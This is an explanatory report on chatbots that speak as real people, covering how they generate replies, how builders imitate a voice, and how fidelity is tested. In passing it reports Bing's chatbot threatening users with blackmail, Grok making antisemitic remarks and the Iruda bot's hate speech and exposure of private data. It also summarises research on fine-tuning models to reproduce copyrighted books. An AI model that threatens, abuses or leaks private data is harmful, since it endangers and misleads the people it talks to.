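# Chatbots that speak as a real person: how they imitate a voice and why they say alarming or bizarre things

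## What a persona chatbot is and how it produces new sentences

In a 2011 episode of the television series NOVA, an android modelled on the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick answered a question about a machine uprising by promising to keep its questioner "warm and safe in my people-zoo", according to Daily Dot's *Sci-fi author’s robotic clone plans to keep humans in a ‘people zoo’*. The android is an early example of a persona chatbot, a conversational program that answers as a particular person or character. This report covers those that speak as a real person, living or dead, called the source person. Builders take the voice from a source text, which may be published writings, interviews, private messages or transcripts of speech. Most of the program's replies are novel statements, meaning that they appear nowhere in the source text. These new replies distinguish a persona chatbot from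 a searchable archive or a book of quotations, and they are why people argue over what the chatbot's replies mean.

People build these systems for several purposes. Some imitate authors, like the Dick android, which at first drew on thousands of pages of his journals, letters and published writings, according to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick* page. Others simulate the dead for the bereaved. Researchers call these griefbots, deadbots or digital ghosts, and *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) defines them as AI-driven representations that converse in the first person as if they were the departed. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) mentions two such services, Project December, which people have used to converse with a model trained on a loved one's texts, and HereAfter AI, which lets relatives ask questions and hear answers in the person's recorded voice. Companies also offer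 celebrity characters, teachers let classes question historical figures, and some people train a model on their own messages to create a chatbot that imitates them.

### How a language model writes a reply

The Dick android predates large language models, the technology behind most persona chatbots today. Given a stretch of text, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit that writing as closely as possible. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the loop that turns these predictions into prose. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling, then adds it to the end of the text and runs the model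 again on the lengthened text. The loop usually ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply.

In a conversation, the text that the model reads includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), what the user has written, and the model's own earlier replies. Call all of this $c$, and call the tokens of the new reply $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its steps, a rule that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for token sequences in general:

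$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a user asks a chatbot that speaks as a dead novelist how he is. To use invented numbers, the model gives "Still" a probability of 0.20 as the first word. If "Still" is chosen, the model gives "writing" a probability of 0.30 as the next word and "dead" a probability of 0.05. The probability that the answer starts with "Still writing" is then 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and the probability that it starts with "Still dead" is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. A user who asks once will probably not see "Still dead", but if ten thousand users ask, about a hundred will, even though the program and its instructions are the same for all of them. Operators can use a setting called temperature to concentrate the probability on the likeliest words or spread it more evenly, but as long as words are drawn at random, the same question can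 get different answers.

### Why the reply is usually new

The same multiplication explains most of the novelty. If only five tokens were plausible at each step, a reply of twenty tokens could take 5²⁰ forms, or about 95 trillion. Any author's collected works contain at most a tiny fraction of these, and a model that samples each token will seldom produce a sentence that somebody has already written. But it will constantly reuse short phrases, as people do.

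In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) compared text from several models, small by present standards, with the models' training data. Sequences of more than six words were almost always new. Pairs and triples of words were mostly old, more so than in human writing. Models occasionally copied much longer passages, and GPT-2 reproduced some of over 1,000 words. The researchers suspected that this happens to text that recurs in the training data. For example, one 100-word sequence from Wikipedia's formulaic articles on the Boat Race occurs 56 times in the training set, and all three models trained on Wikipedia generated it.

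Larger models seem to copy somewhat more. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that generated text was less novel than human text for sequences of more than four tokens, and that larger models produced less novel text. Much of the copied material was software licences and boilerplate code, though, which has little bearing on a chatbot that imitates a novelist. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant because it gave commercial chat models ordinary writing tasks. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the text was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. Fifty characters is eight or nine words, and some of the matches were just common phrases. Only about 2.5% of replies contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% a match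 of 1,000. Explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did, and half of the short stories contained no 50-character match. These figures are lower bounds, since the researchers could search only a sample of the web that ended in March 2022. Human writers given the same tasks copied less, with a median overlap of zero. Replies in character are probably more like short stories than encyclopedia entries, but the study did not test persona chatbots.

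The main exception is that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce long passages from published books. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text, and an author's books are an obvious choice for anyone building a persona chatbot. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, gave an unmodified GPT-4o plot summaries from 81 books and asked it for excerpts in the authors' styles. It never reproduced a run of more than 26 words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to expand summaries of novels into the novelists' actual text. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that had not been used in the fine-tuning, with single runs of over 460 words. The copied text must have come from the models' original training, because fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels also led them to reproduce *The Handmaid's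 Tale* to much the same extent, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had almost no effect.

The headline percentage needs careful reading because it pools 100 attempts at each passage and counts any match of five words or more. In the experiments that trained on one author and tested on others, about three quarters of the matched words were in matches of only five to nine words. A user chatting with a simulated novelist also doesn't supply plot summaries a hundred times. Still, a builder who fine-tunes on a famous writer should expect some apparently new remarks to be quotations. The original model has probably never seen a private person's letters, so any copying from them would have to come from the fine-tuning itself.

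More novel output also tends to make less sense. When McCoy and colleagues changed the sampling settings to make output more novel, quality fell every time, at least by their automatic stand-in for human judgment. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), which relied on close reading by experts, likewise found that highly novel wording in model output often made less sense in context. Part of the reason is probably that original and senseless phrases can both be improbable continuations, and random sampling does not distinguish between them.

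### Sounding like someone without being them

To continue a speech by Barack Obama convincingly, a model needs some internal representation of how he builds a sentence, what he tends to argue and what he would avoid. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes this point and illustrates it with a story that a model completed. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. This doesn't imply that the model wants a job, because the ambition belongs to David, a character. Marks and colleagues therefore think it makes sense to talk about a character's beliefs and goals, but they are much more cautious about the model's own.

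A persona chatbot's memories work in a similar way. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot with no hidden notes doesn't choose an object in advance. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, then names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A persona chatbot that recalls the name of a childhood dog may be doing the same thing. Unless the name is in the source text or the model learned it in training, regenerating the reply can produce a different name.

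Researchers disagree about how far this account goes. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the model has no authentic voice beneath its characters, so a threat coaxed out of a chatbot does not expose an entity with its own agenda. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats whether language models "really" have beliefs as a matter for philosophical debate, and allows that additions such as persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a self and having one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their own account is, and they leave open whether some source of goal-directed behaviour exists outside the character. Interpreting an ordinary reply requires only the much weaker claim that a model can write "I always hated Los Angeles" in a dead man's voice without hating anything, even if the man never hated Los Angeles.

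### Base models and assistant models

The first and largest round of training produces a base model, which only continues text. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

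That further training turns a base model into an assistant model, which tries to be helpful and refuses harmful requests. In the classic recipe that Lambert describes, developers first fine-tune the base model on well-written answers to questions, so that it learns to answer a question when before it might have continued with more questions. People then compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. Finally, the developers have the assistant write many answers and adjust it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Companies now add further stages, but the resulting model still has a consistent manner. It is warm, orderly and careful, and it often uses lists. Marks and colleagues describe that manner as a character too. On their account, the base model can simulate many people, and the later training selects and refines one of them,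 "the Assistant".

Either kind of model can speak as a real person. With a base model, the builder writes a short preamble announcing a conversation with the source person, adds some sample dialogue, and ends with a cue for the next speaker. The model then continues the dialogue. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a chatbot built this way, without further training, is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text. With an assistant model, the builder can put the request in the system prompt. Lambert gives the toy example of instructing a friendly chatbot to always answer in the style of a pirate.

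Most builders start with an assistant model, because it follows instructions and is what companies sell. They then tell it to stop sounding like an assistant, but instructions don't fully remove its trained manner. For example, a chatbot playing a gruff novelist may respond to a complaint about insomnia with sympathy and five bullet points on caffeine. Builders have reason to suppress this manner, but the developers trained the model's restraint along with its politeness, so suppressing the politeness may also weaken the restraint.

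### Four kinds of troubling reply

Chatbots' threats, offensive opinions, invented facts and nonsense have different causes, and a fix for one can be useless for another. News reports tend not to distinguish between them.

An alarming reply is one that threatens, frightens or abuses someone, or urges harm, whatever caused it. The clearest example is a threat, which announces harm to the user or to other people. Shanahan and colleagues recount that after Microsoft built a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, users reported that the chatbot had threatened them with blackmail.

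An offensive opinion from a persona chatbot may be one that the real person held. For example, a classroom chatbot that speaks as a nineteenth-century politician whose speeches defended slavery might defend it when a pupil asks. The reply is an accurate imitation, but whoever runs the system has to decide whether that is what the classroom needs. Other offensive output has no such record behind it and can't be defended as accurate imitation. Anthropic recalls that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for a brief period sometimes identified itself as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

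Invented facts often look harmless. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model running a vending machine promised to deliver one buyer's order by hand and described itself as wearing a blue blazer and red tie. They attribute this to the human characters the model draws on when it simulates an assistant. A chatbot simulating someone's late father could similarly describe a fond memory of a holiday that never took place, and the family might well believe it.

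Chatbots also give bizarre replies, which are incoherent, off the subject or absurd for the source person, but not threatening. Marks and colleagues, for example, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model wrote in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered that it was not, then apologized on the next line and said it was correct. The researchers' best guess is that the model was combining two incompatible expectations about its character, that it is knowledgeable and that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

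A sentence can fit more than one of these kinds, and it is often impossible to tell which from the wording alone. If a simulated grandfather says he never forgave his brother and hopes the man suffers, the model may be repeating a grudge from the grandfather's letters or may have made it up, and the only way to find out is to check the letters.

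## Giving a model a particular person's voice

A builder who wants a chatbot to speak as someone's late grandfather starts from the grandfather's letters, whichever method of imitation they use. What the letters contain and how carefully the builder prepares them matter as much as the method, because every method copies the faults in the letters along with the voice.

### Choosing and preparing the source text

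Interviews and letters are usually the best material. In both, the person speaks as himself to somebody else, often in answer to a question, which is what a chatbot has to do. But magazine editors tidy and shorten what people say, so a printed interview can be smoother than the original speech. Letters leave out whatever the recipient already knew, and their style depends on who the recipient is. Essays and lectures are good evidence of a person's opinions, but a chatbot that has learned only from them will probably lecture users rather than converse with them.

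Novels are riskier because most of their sentences belong to a narrator or to characters, and novelists give eloquent lines to characters they despise. If a murderer in a novel explains why the weak deserve what they get, a chatbot that treats the passage as the writer's own speech may present that view as the writer's, giving an alarming reply to an innocent question about poverty. Novels contain much of a writer's vocabulary and rhythm, but they are much weaker evidence of what he believed or how he talked in conversation. In translated work, part of the style is the translator's. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, kept to one translator for each foreign-language author whose voice they imitated.

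The builder then marks who is speaking. Without speaker labels, the model learns to produce the interviewer's questions as readily as the answers, and the finished chatbot may start interviewing its users. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) put a label before every turn of a conversation and ended the base model's prompt with the label of the person it was to simulate. They stopped the output at the next speaker's label because a base model will otherwise write the other side of the conversation too.

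The passages' dates matter because people change their minds. If a writer defended a war in 1968 and regretted it in 2005, a chatbot given undated passages may state either view as his current one. Dates also let the builder choose the simulated person's age and leave out everything he said later.

Duplicates are common in interviews, since newspapers reprint them and people retell their favourite stories. A model is more likely to repeat text word for word if it recurs in the training data, as McCoy and colleagues suspected. Exact copies are easy to remove, but retold stories require judgment. An anecdote that someone told six times was evidently part of how they talked, so keeping one or two versions is a reasonable compromise.

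The builder sets aside part of this text for testing before training the model. If the model has already seen the real answer to a question, asking that question tests its memory more than its ability to imitate. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore kept the passages their test was based on out of the training text. With interviews, it is safer to hold back whole conversations than scattered answers, because people repeat themselves within a conversation. Even this is imperfect for a famous author, since the original model may have been initially trained on the held-back passages.

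### Iruda, a chatbot built on private messages

Private messages are the closest written record of how most people talk, but they are full of things nobody meant to publish. In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Iruda, also called Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The student was fictional, but her lines came from real people. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company had collected KakaoTalk messages through two of its other apps. It trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion of them, from 600,000 users. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected her replies.

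Complaints about hate speech followed within weeks. Iruda said that it "despised" gay people and would "rather die" than live with a disability, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*. Asked about trans people, it answered "Yuck, I really hate them", as quoted in The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021). DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes the chatbot as effectively hijacked by its users, which might explain how the conversations reached these subjects but not the wording of the replies. If Iruda could only select stored messages, somebody had once typed each of those sentences to a friend or a partner, perhaps as a joke or about something else entirely. In that case, the replies were offensive partly because the software had removed them from the conversations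 in which they first made sense.

The replies also seem to have exposed private details. Choi reports in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that users said they had seen real names, bank account numbers and account holders' names. Scatter Lab answered that there was no risk of a leak because anonymization had reduced the database to separate sentences (The Korea Times, 2021). But a single sentence can still reveal private details, such as an address.

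South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. The company had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. Its apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission held that users could not have foreseen a chatbot from that phrase and had not given explicit consent. In April 2021 it fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations.

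Scatter Lab had suspended Iruda 19 days after its launch. The version that replaced it in October 2022, Iruda 2.0, composed its own sentences using a generative model called Luda Gen1, according to Lee, a reporter for the newspaper Asia Economy. The company had also thrown away all its earlier training data, according to a later article in the same newspaper. Both changes were necessary, because a model that composes its own sentences can still reproduce private details from its training text. In the lawsuit over the original chatbot, a Seoul court awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each in June 2025. The court rejected the company's argument that it had pseudonymized the data well enough. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

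When a family builds a griefbot from a dead man's phone, the data includes messages that other people wrote to him, and his own messages mention other people's illnesses, debts and addresses. The family should remove these details before choosing a method, because a bot built with any of the three main methods can repeat them.

### Describing the person in a system prompt

The simplest method is to write a system prompt that describes the person and includes samples of their speech. This leaves the model itself unchanged. In the formula for the probability of a reply, it changes only $c$, the text the model reads before answering. The model continues patterns in that text, so twenty short, irritable sample answers make its next answer more likely to be short and irritable.

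Chakrabarty and colleagues used an elaborate prompt of this kind, with 20 excerpts from across an author's work, a description of the author's style that doctoral students of English literature helped prepare, and a detailed account of what the new passage should be about. Most builders use much less. A page of description and a few dozen exchanges are enough to start with, and the result is ready in an afternoon. The method is good at copying facts and opinions stated in the prompt, and obvious habits such as a catchphrase or a formal way of addressing people.

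An assistant model told to play a particular person typically produces a caricature. Kang and colleagues had models play travellers planning a day out, each with a private list of wishes. In one case, when the other party asked how the traveller was, the real person and a base model both said they were fine. An assistant model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, preferably COVID-friendly with outdoor seating. On average, assistant models appeared to express three to seven times as many wishes per message as people or base models did, partly because they repeated the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to count. A persona chatbot is likely to repeat details from its description of a person in the same way. If the prompt mentions a divorce, a bad knee and a dislike of Los Angeles, the chatbot may mention all three in its first answer.

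A short description also fits many different people. Kang and colleagues note that running a model twice with the same few traits can produce two people whose other traits conflict, which they don't regard as a fault in the model. Their remedy is to add each new trait to the text that the model reads next time. Another is to begin with a long life story, which leaves less for the model to make up. Neither fixes a third weakness, which is that models have trouble leaving out knowledge the person wouldn't have. A simulated Victorian doctor may mention antibiotics unless the prompt rules them out, and a prompt cannot list everything he didn't know.

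### Retrieving what the person said

Retrieval supplies the model with relevant passages for each question. The builder first cuts the source text into passages of perhaps 200 words, keeping the speaker labels and dates. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Its developers have trained it so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks something, the software turns the question into a vector $q$ and compares it with each passage's vector $d$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

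$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The software adds the highest-scoring passages, say the top five, to the prompt with the question. If a user asks a simulated novelist whether he regretted giving up teaching, the search might find a 1987 interview about his resignation and a letter to a former student, and the model can base its answer on both.

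This method needs source text that covers the subjects people will ask about. It needs no training, so a builder can add a newly found letter in minutes, or delete one if a relative objects. It is the best of the three at reproducing specific facts and opinions, and the operator can log which passages the model read before it wrote a strange reply. It is less certain to reproduce the voice, because the model sees only a few passages at a time and may express the person's opinions in the style of an assistant.

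Most failures start with the search. A question about the death of a brother may bring up a passage about the death of a dog. Sarcasm looks sincere once the software has separated it from the surrounding conversation. If the source text contains nothing relevant, the search still returns the five nearest passages, and the model may invent an answer that seems to follow from them. Builders can set a minimum similarity and instruct the model to say "I don't know", although a chatbot that says this often is less enjoyable to talk to. The first Iruda was an extreme form of retrieval because it used stored messages as its replies.

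### Fine-tuning on the person's words

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. The builder prepares examples, each consisting of a context $c$ (such as an interviewer's question) and the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$ with which the source person really answered. Training adjusts the parameters, written $\theta$, to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible across all the examples:

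$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(w_t\mid c,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as the first round of training, but over one author instead of an enormous mixture. Suppose an interviewer once asked the invented novelist how he was and he said "Still writing". The original model gave those two words probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30, so the loss is the average of 1.61 and 1.20, or about 1.41. If training raises the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.60, the loss falls to about 0.60. Builders usually count only the source person's words in the loss and keep the interviewer's questions as context, so that the model doesn't learn to talk like the interviewer.

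Lowering this loss directly teaches the model the novelist's word choice, sentence length and punctuation, but the loss doesn't measure whether a statement is true. If the novelist always answered questions about his childhood with exact street names, the model learns to supply exact street names, even for questions no interviewer asked him.

A large model has billions of parameters, and adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. Most of a model's parameters sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the model's activations. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains a tall, thin matrix $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and a short, wide matrix $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The model then uses

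$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where the builder chooses the rank $r$, often somewhere between 4 and 64, and a scaling constant $\alpha$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training normally starts with $B$ full of zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before. The limit on rank means that the addition can change a matrix's output in at most $r$ independent directions. In practice this is often enough for a manner of speaking, though it is a poor way to store a thousand biographical facts. The trained adapter is a small file, and one model can serve many personas by swapping files. The operator can also switch the adapter off and ask a question again, to see whether an odd answer depended on it.

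Interviews already consist of questions and answers, but most other writing doesn't. Chakrabarty and colleagues worked around this with instruction back-translation. They cut each author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Then they trained GPT-4o to write each excerpt from its description and the author's name. Someone building a chatbot from a person's letters can similarly have a model write the question that each paragraph would answer, then check that the questions are sensible.

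It is less clear how much text fine-tuning needs. Chakrabarty and colleagues saw no relation between the quantity of an author's work and the quality of the imitation, although one author in their study had only two books and another had 22. Two books are still likely to total 100,000 words or more, so the result is little evidence of how well fine-tuning would imitate a man who left forty letters.

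Fine-tuning copies style better than the other methods, but its closeness to the text also causes its failures. The model may reproduce long passages without marking them as quotations. When Liu and colleagues trained and tested models on books by the same author, they recovered between 2.5 and 10.8 times as much of a test book as they had from the unmodified GPT-4o. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that fine-tuned output was sometimes ungrammatical or slightly inconsistent. Corrections are also slow, because removing one letter from the training data means training the model again. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the persona, so the builder has to test for this separately.

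### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

Chakrabarty and colleagues directly compared the first and third methods. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same prompt as the writers. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o on all the author's published work that they could use. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt without knowing which was which. They chose the better written one or, with the author's original passage beside them, the one closer to its style. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online made 10,920 choices in total.

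| Readers and method | Closer to the author's style: odds ratio (AI's share of choices) | Better written: odds ratio (AI's share of choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned models | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, fine-tuned models | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

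The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages behind them. Each one divides the odds that readers picked the AI's excerpt by the odds that they picked the human's. If readers pick the AI's 74% of the time, its odds are about 2.85 to 1 and the human's are about 0.35 to 1, which gives a ratio of roughly 8. The percentages for fine-tuned models are the paper's own estimates, and those for prompted models follow from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic. Still, trained writers' preferences reversed by a large margin, at least on style. They preferred the human's excerpt to the prompted AI's about seven times in ten, both for style and for writing quality. With fine-tuned models, they chose the AI's excerpt as closer to the author's style about three times in four, but as better written only 58% of the time.

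Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of machine writing. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Statistical analysis suggested that clichés partly explained why the trained writers disliked detectable text, and that this effect nearly disappeared after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw output cost a median of $81 per author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers in a very similar experiment.

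The comparison somewhat favored fine-tuning, because the researchers ran the fine-tuned excerpts through GPT-4o again to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips, and regenerated any that repeated the author's text or left out required content. A live chatbot would have to do all this automatically before each reply. The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones may imitate better from a prompt alone. The study also involved no conversation, and readers can't tell from an excerpt, even one that sounds exactly like Margaret Atwood, how she would answer a question on a subject she has never discussed.

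### Base models with a supervisor

Kang and colleagues ask whether an assistant model is the right place to start at all. They describe a base model as a mixture of personas. Write $u$ for the next thing said in a conversation, $c$ for the conversation so far, and $z$ for the speaker, including his beliefs and mood. The probability of $u$ is then an average over everyone who might be speaking:

$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz$$

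At the start of a conversation, the distribution over possible speakers, $p(z\mid c)$, is broad because almost anyone could be talking. As the speaker reveals more, it narrows, and so do a base model's predictions. Assistant training interferes with this step by rewarding one consistent voice, so the personality in $z$ comes to depend very little on the conversation.

To test this, the researchers took real conversations from five collections, removed one person's next message and had models write eight replacements. The full results cover six base models with up to 24 billion parameters and the assistant made from each. One measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. On Reddit discussions, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on what people really wrote and 16.5 on its own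 output. The assistant version had a perplexity of 32.2 on the human writing and 2.8 on its own. It predicted its own writing much better than human writing, but a model needs to predict human writing well to imitate a person.

A second measure, MAUVE, compares a whole set of human messages with a set of generated ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the sets are statistically indistinguishable.

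| Collection | Base models | Assistant models | Base model with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions | 0.96–0.97 | 0.41–0.90 | 0.92–0.93 |
| WildChat (people using chatbots) | 0.86–0.97 | 0.46–0.87 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS-Chat (people using chatbots) | 0.82–0.95 | 0.59–0.83 | 0.94–0.96 |
| MultiWOZ (people making bookings) | 0.62–0.71 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.40–0.87 |
| DialOp (people planning a trip) | 0.46–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 | 0.57 |

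Within each pair, the base model came closer to the human messages on four of the five collections. On the fifth, MultiWOZ, the two Qwen2.5 assistants slightly outscored their base versions. Base models also varied more from one attempt to the next, as different people would.

Base models sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what the simulated person wanted, and either fault would produce bizarre replies in a persona chatbot. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that base models can write things people might consider harmful. They did not measure how often this happens, so their paper gives no rate to compare with the gain in realism.

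They propose pairing the two kinds of model in what they call a tandem model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and an assistant model reads the conversation, compares the candidates and picks one. The assistant may not change a word, so it can't add its own style. According to the paper's abstract, tandem models have the best overall accuracy and diversity, but the results in the paper's tables are more mixed. On MultiWOZ, one tandem scored 0.87 and another, with a different base model, only 0.40. Tandems also produced less varied replies than their base models did alone. Among eight replies to the same Reddit discussion, Mistral's base model produced the equivalent of about 6.2 distinct ones, compared with 5.4 for the tandem built on it and 5.1 for Mistral's assistant.

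Kang and colleagues also suggest telling the supervisor to filter out harmful candidates, though they did not test this. In a persona chatbot, it could discard a threat before the user saw it. If the chatbot imitated a man famous for his rude remarks, the supervisor might discard all of those too, so the builder would have to specify what counts as rude for him and what counts as dangerous.

Kang and colleagues simulated strangers from short conversations, and nobody knows how well their results apply to one named person with a large body of writing. Despite their results, an assistant model can be a workable starting point. GPT-4o, an assistant model, convinced trained writers after fine-tuning on a single author. The evidence against assistant models is strongest when they imitate someone from a prompt alone.

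### A worked choice: 300 pages of interviews and ten novels

Suppose a novelist agrees to a chatbot that answers readers' questions in her voice. The builder has 300 pages of interviews and her ten novels. At 350 words a page, the interviews come to about 105,000 words. If two-thirds of those words are hers and her answers average 140 words, the interviews contain about 500 answers. The novels might total 700,000 words, ten times what she says in the interviews. A model trained on everything together would learn mostly to narrate, and it would mix her characters' opinions with her own.

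The best first version is an assistant model with a system prompt and retrieval. The builder sets aside about a tenth of the interviews, keeping each conversation whole, and labels and dates the rest. The prompt contains a page of description and some twenty exchanges, chosen to show the novelist amused and bored as well as eloquent. Retrieval searches the remaining interviews. Many current models could read all 300 pages with every question, but retrieval costs less and shows which passages an answer drew on. The novels go into a separate index that records the title and speaker of each passage, and the software searches it only when a reader asks about the books. This keeps the chatbot from answering a question about her own view of revenge with a speech by one of her villains.

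The builder next asks the chatbot the questions from the held-back interviews and compares its answers with hers. If it gets her opinions wrong, the builder needs better passages or a better search, since fine-tuning would mostly make the wrong opinions sound more like her. If the opinions are right but the sentences still sound like customer service, it is worth training a LoRA adapter on the roughly 450 remaining answers and keeping retrieval to supply the facts. Three passes over the interviews would cost about $10 at the $25 per million tokens that Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed, so the main expense is the labor of preparing and checking. A base model with a supervisor might sound more natural still, but its risk of harmful replies has not been measured, which is a good reason to try it last for a service open to the public. Fine-tuning on the novels makes sense if readers want new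 fiction in her style, which is close to the task that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested.

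## Testing whether the model sounds and thinks like the person

The fidelity of a persona chatbot is how closely its replies match the real person in style, opinions and facts. Builders have to test each separately, because a chatbot can get one right and the others wrong. A simulated novelist might write in the real woman's short, dry sentences but defend the death penalty, which she spent years campaigning against. A version built on a different model might give her real opinion in generic customer-service language, or get her style and opinions right but name the wrong home town.

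### The Dennett experiment

The best-known test of this kind was done with the cooperation of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, then the most powerful model OpenAI offered, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They trained it four times over on the full set, which held about three million tokens in 1,828 segments, 254 of them from interviews.

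Dennett then wrote answers of 40 to 122 words to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. The researchers gave the model each question under the label "Interviewer", followed by the label "Dennett", and collected four answers per question. They did not select answers for quality, but they discarded some, mostly because they were too short to compare with Dennett's. They also discarded one that described his view in the third person and one that was potentially offensive. One question took 16 attempts to produce four usable answers, and another took 22. A live chatbot would have sent all the discarded answers to its users unless a filter stopped them.

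The study analysed responses from 425 participants. For each of ten questions, experts on Dennett and readers of a philosophy blog saw his answer alongside four from the model and had to pick out his. Paid online participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, did the same for five questions, but were asked to find the answer by "the actual human philosopher". Everyone also rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how closely it resembled something Dennett, or a real philosopher, might say.

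| Group | Correct choices (chance: 20%) | Average rating of Dennett's answers | Average rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Dennett experts | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| 302 blog readers | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| 98 online participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The experts averaged 5.08 out of 10, hardly better than the blog readers and below the researchers' prediction of at least 80%.

It is tempting to read 51% as a coin toss, but with five answers to choose from, it is well above guessing. Suppose an expert recognizes Dennett's answer in some share $k$ of cases and guesses at random in the rest. Then

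$$k+\frac{1-k}{5}=0.508$$

which gives a $k$ of about 0.39. In practice people are more or less sure, and the standard statistical model of such choices allows for that by treating each answer's apparent likeness as normally distributed. On that model, someone who scores 51% with five options would score about 77% with two. So the experts could tell Dennett from his imitation fairly well when they compared the two directly. The test was hard because the model had four chances per question to produce something convincing. On average, each of its 40 answers attracted about 12% of the experts, and nine attracted none of them.

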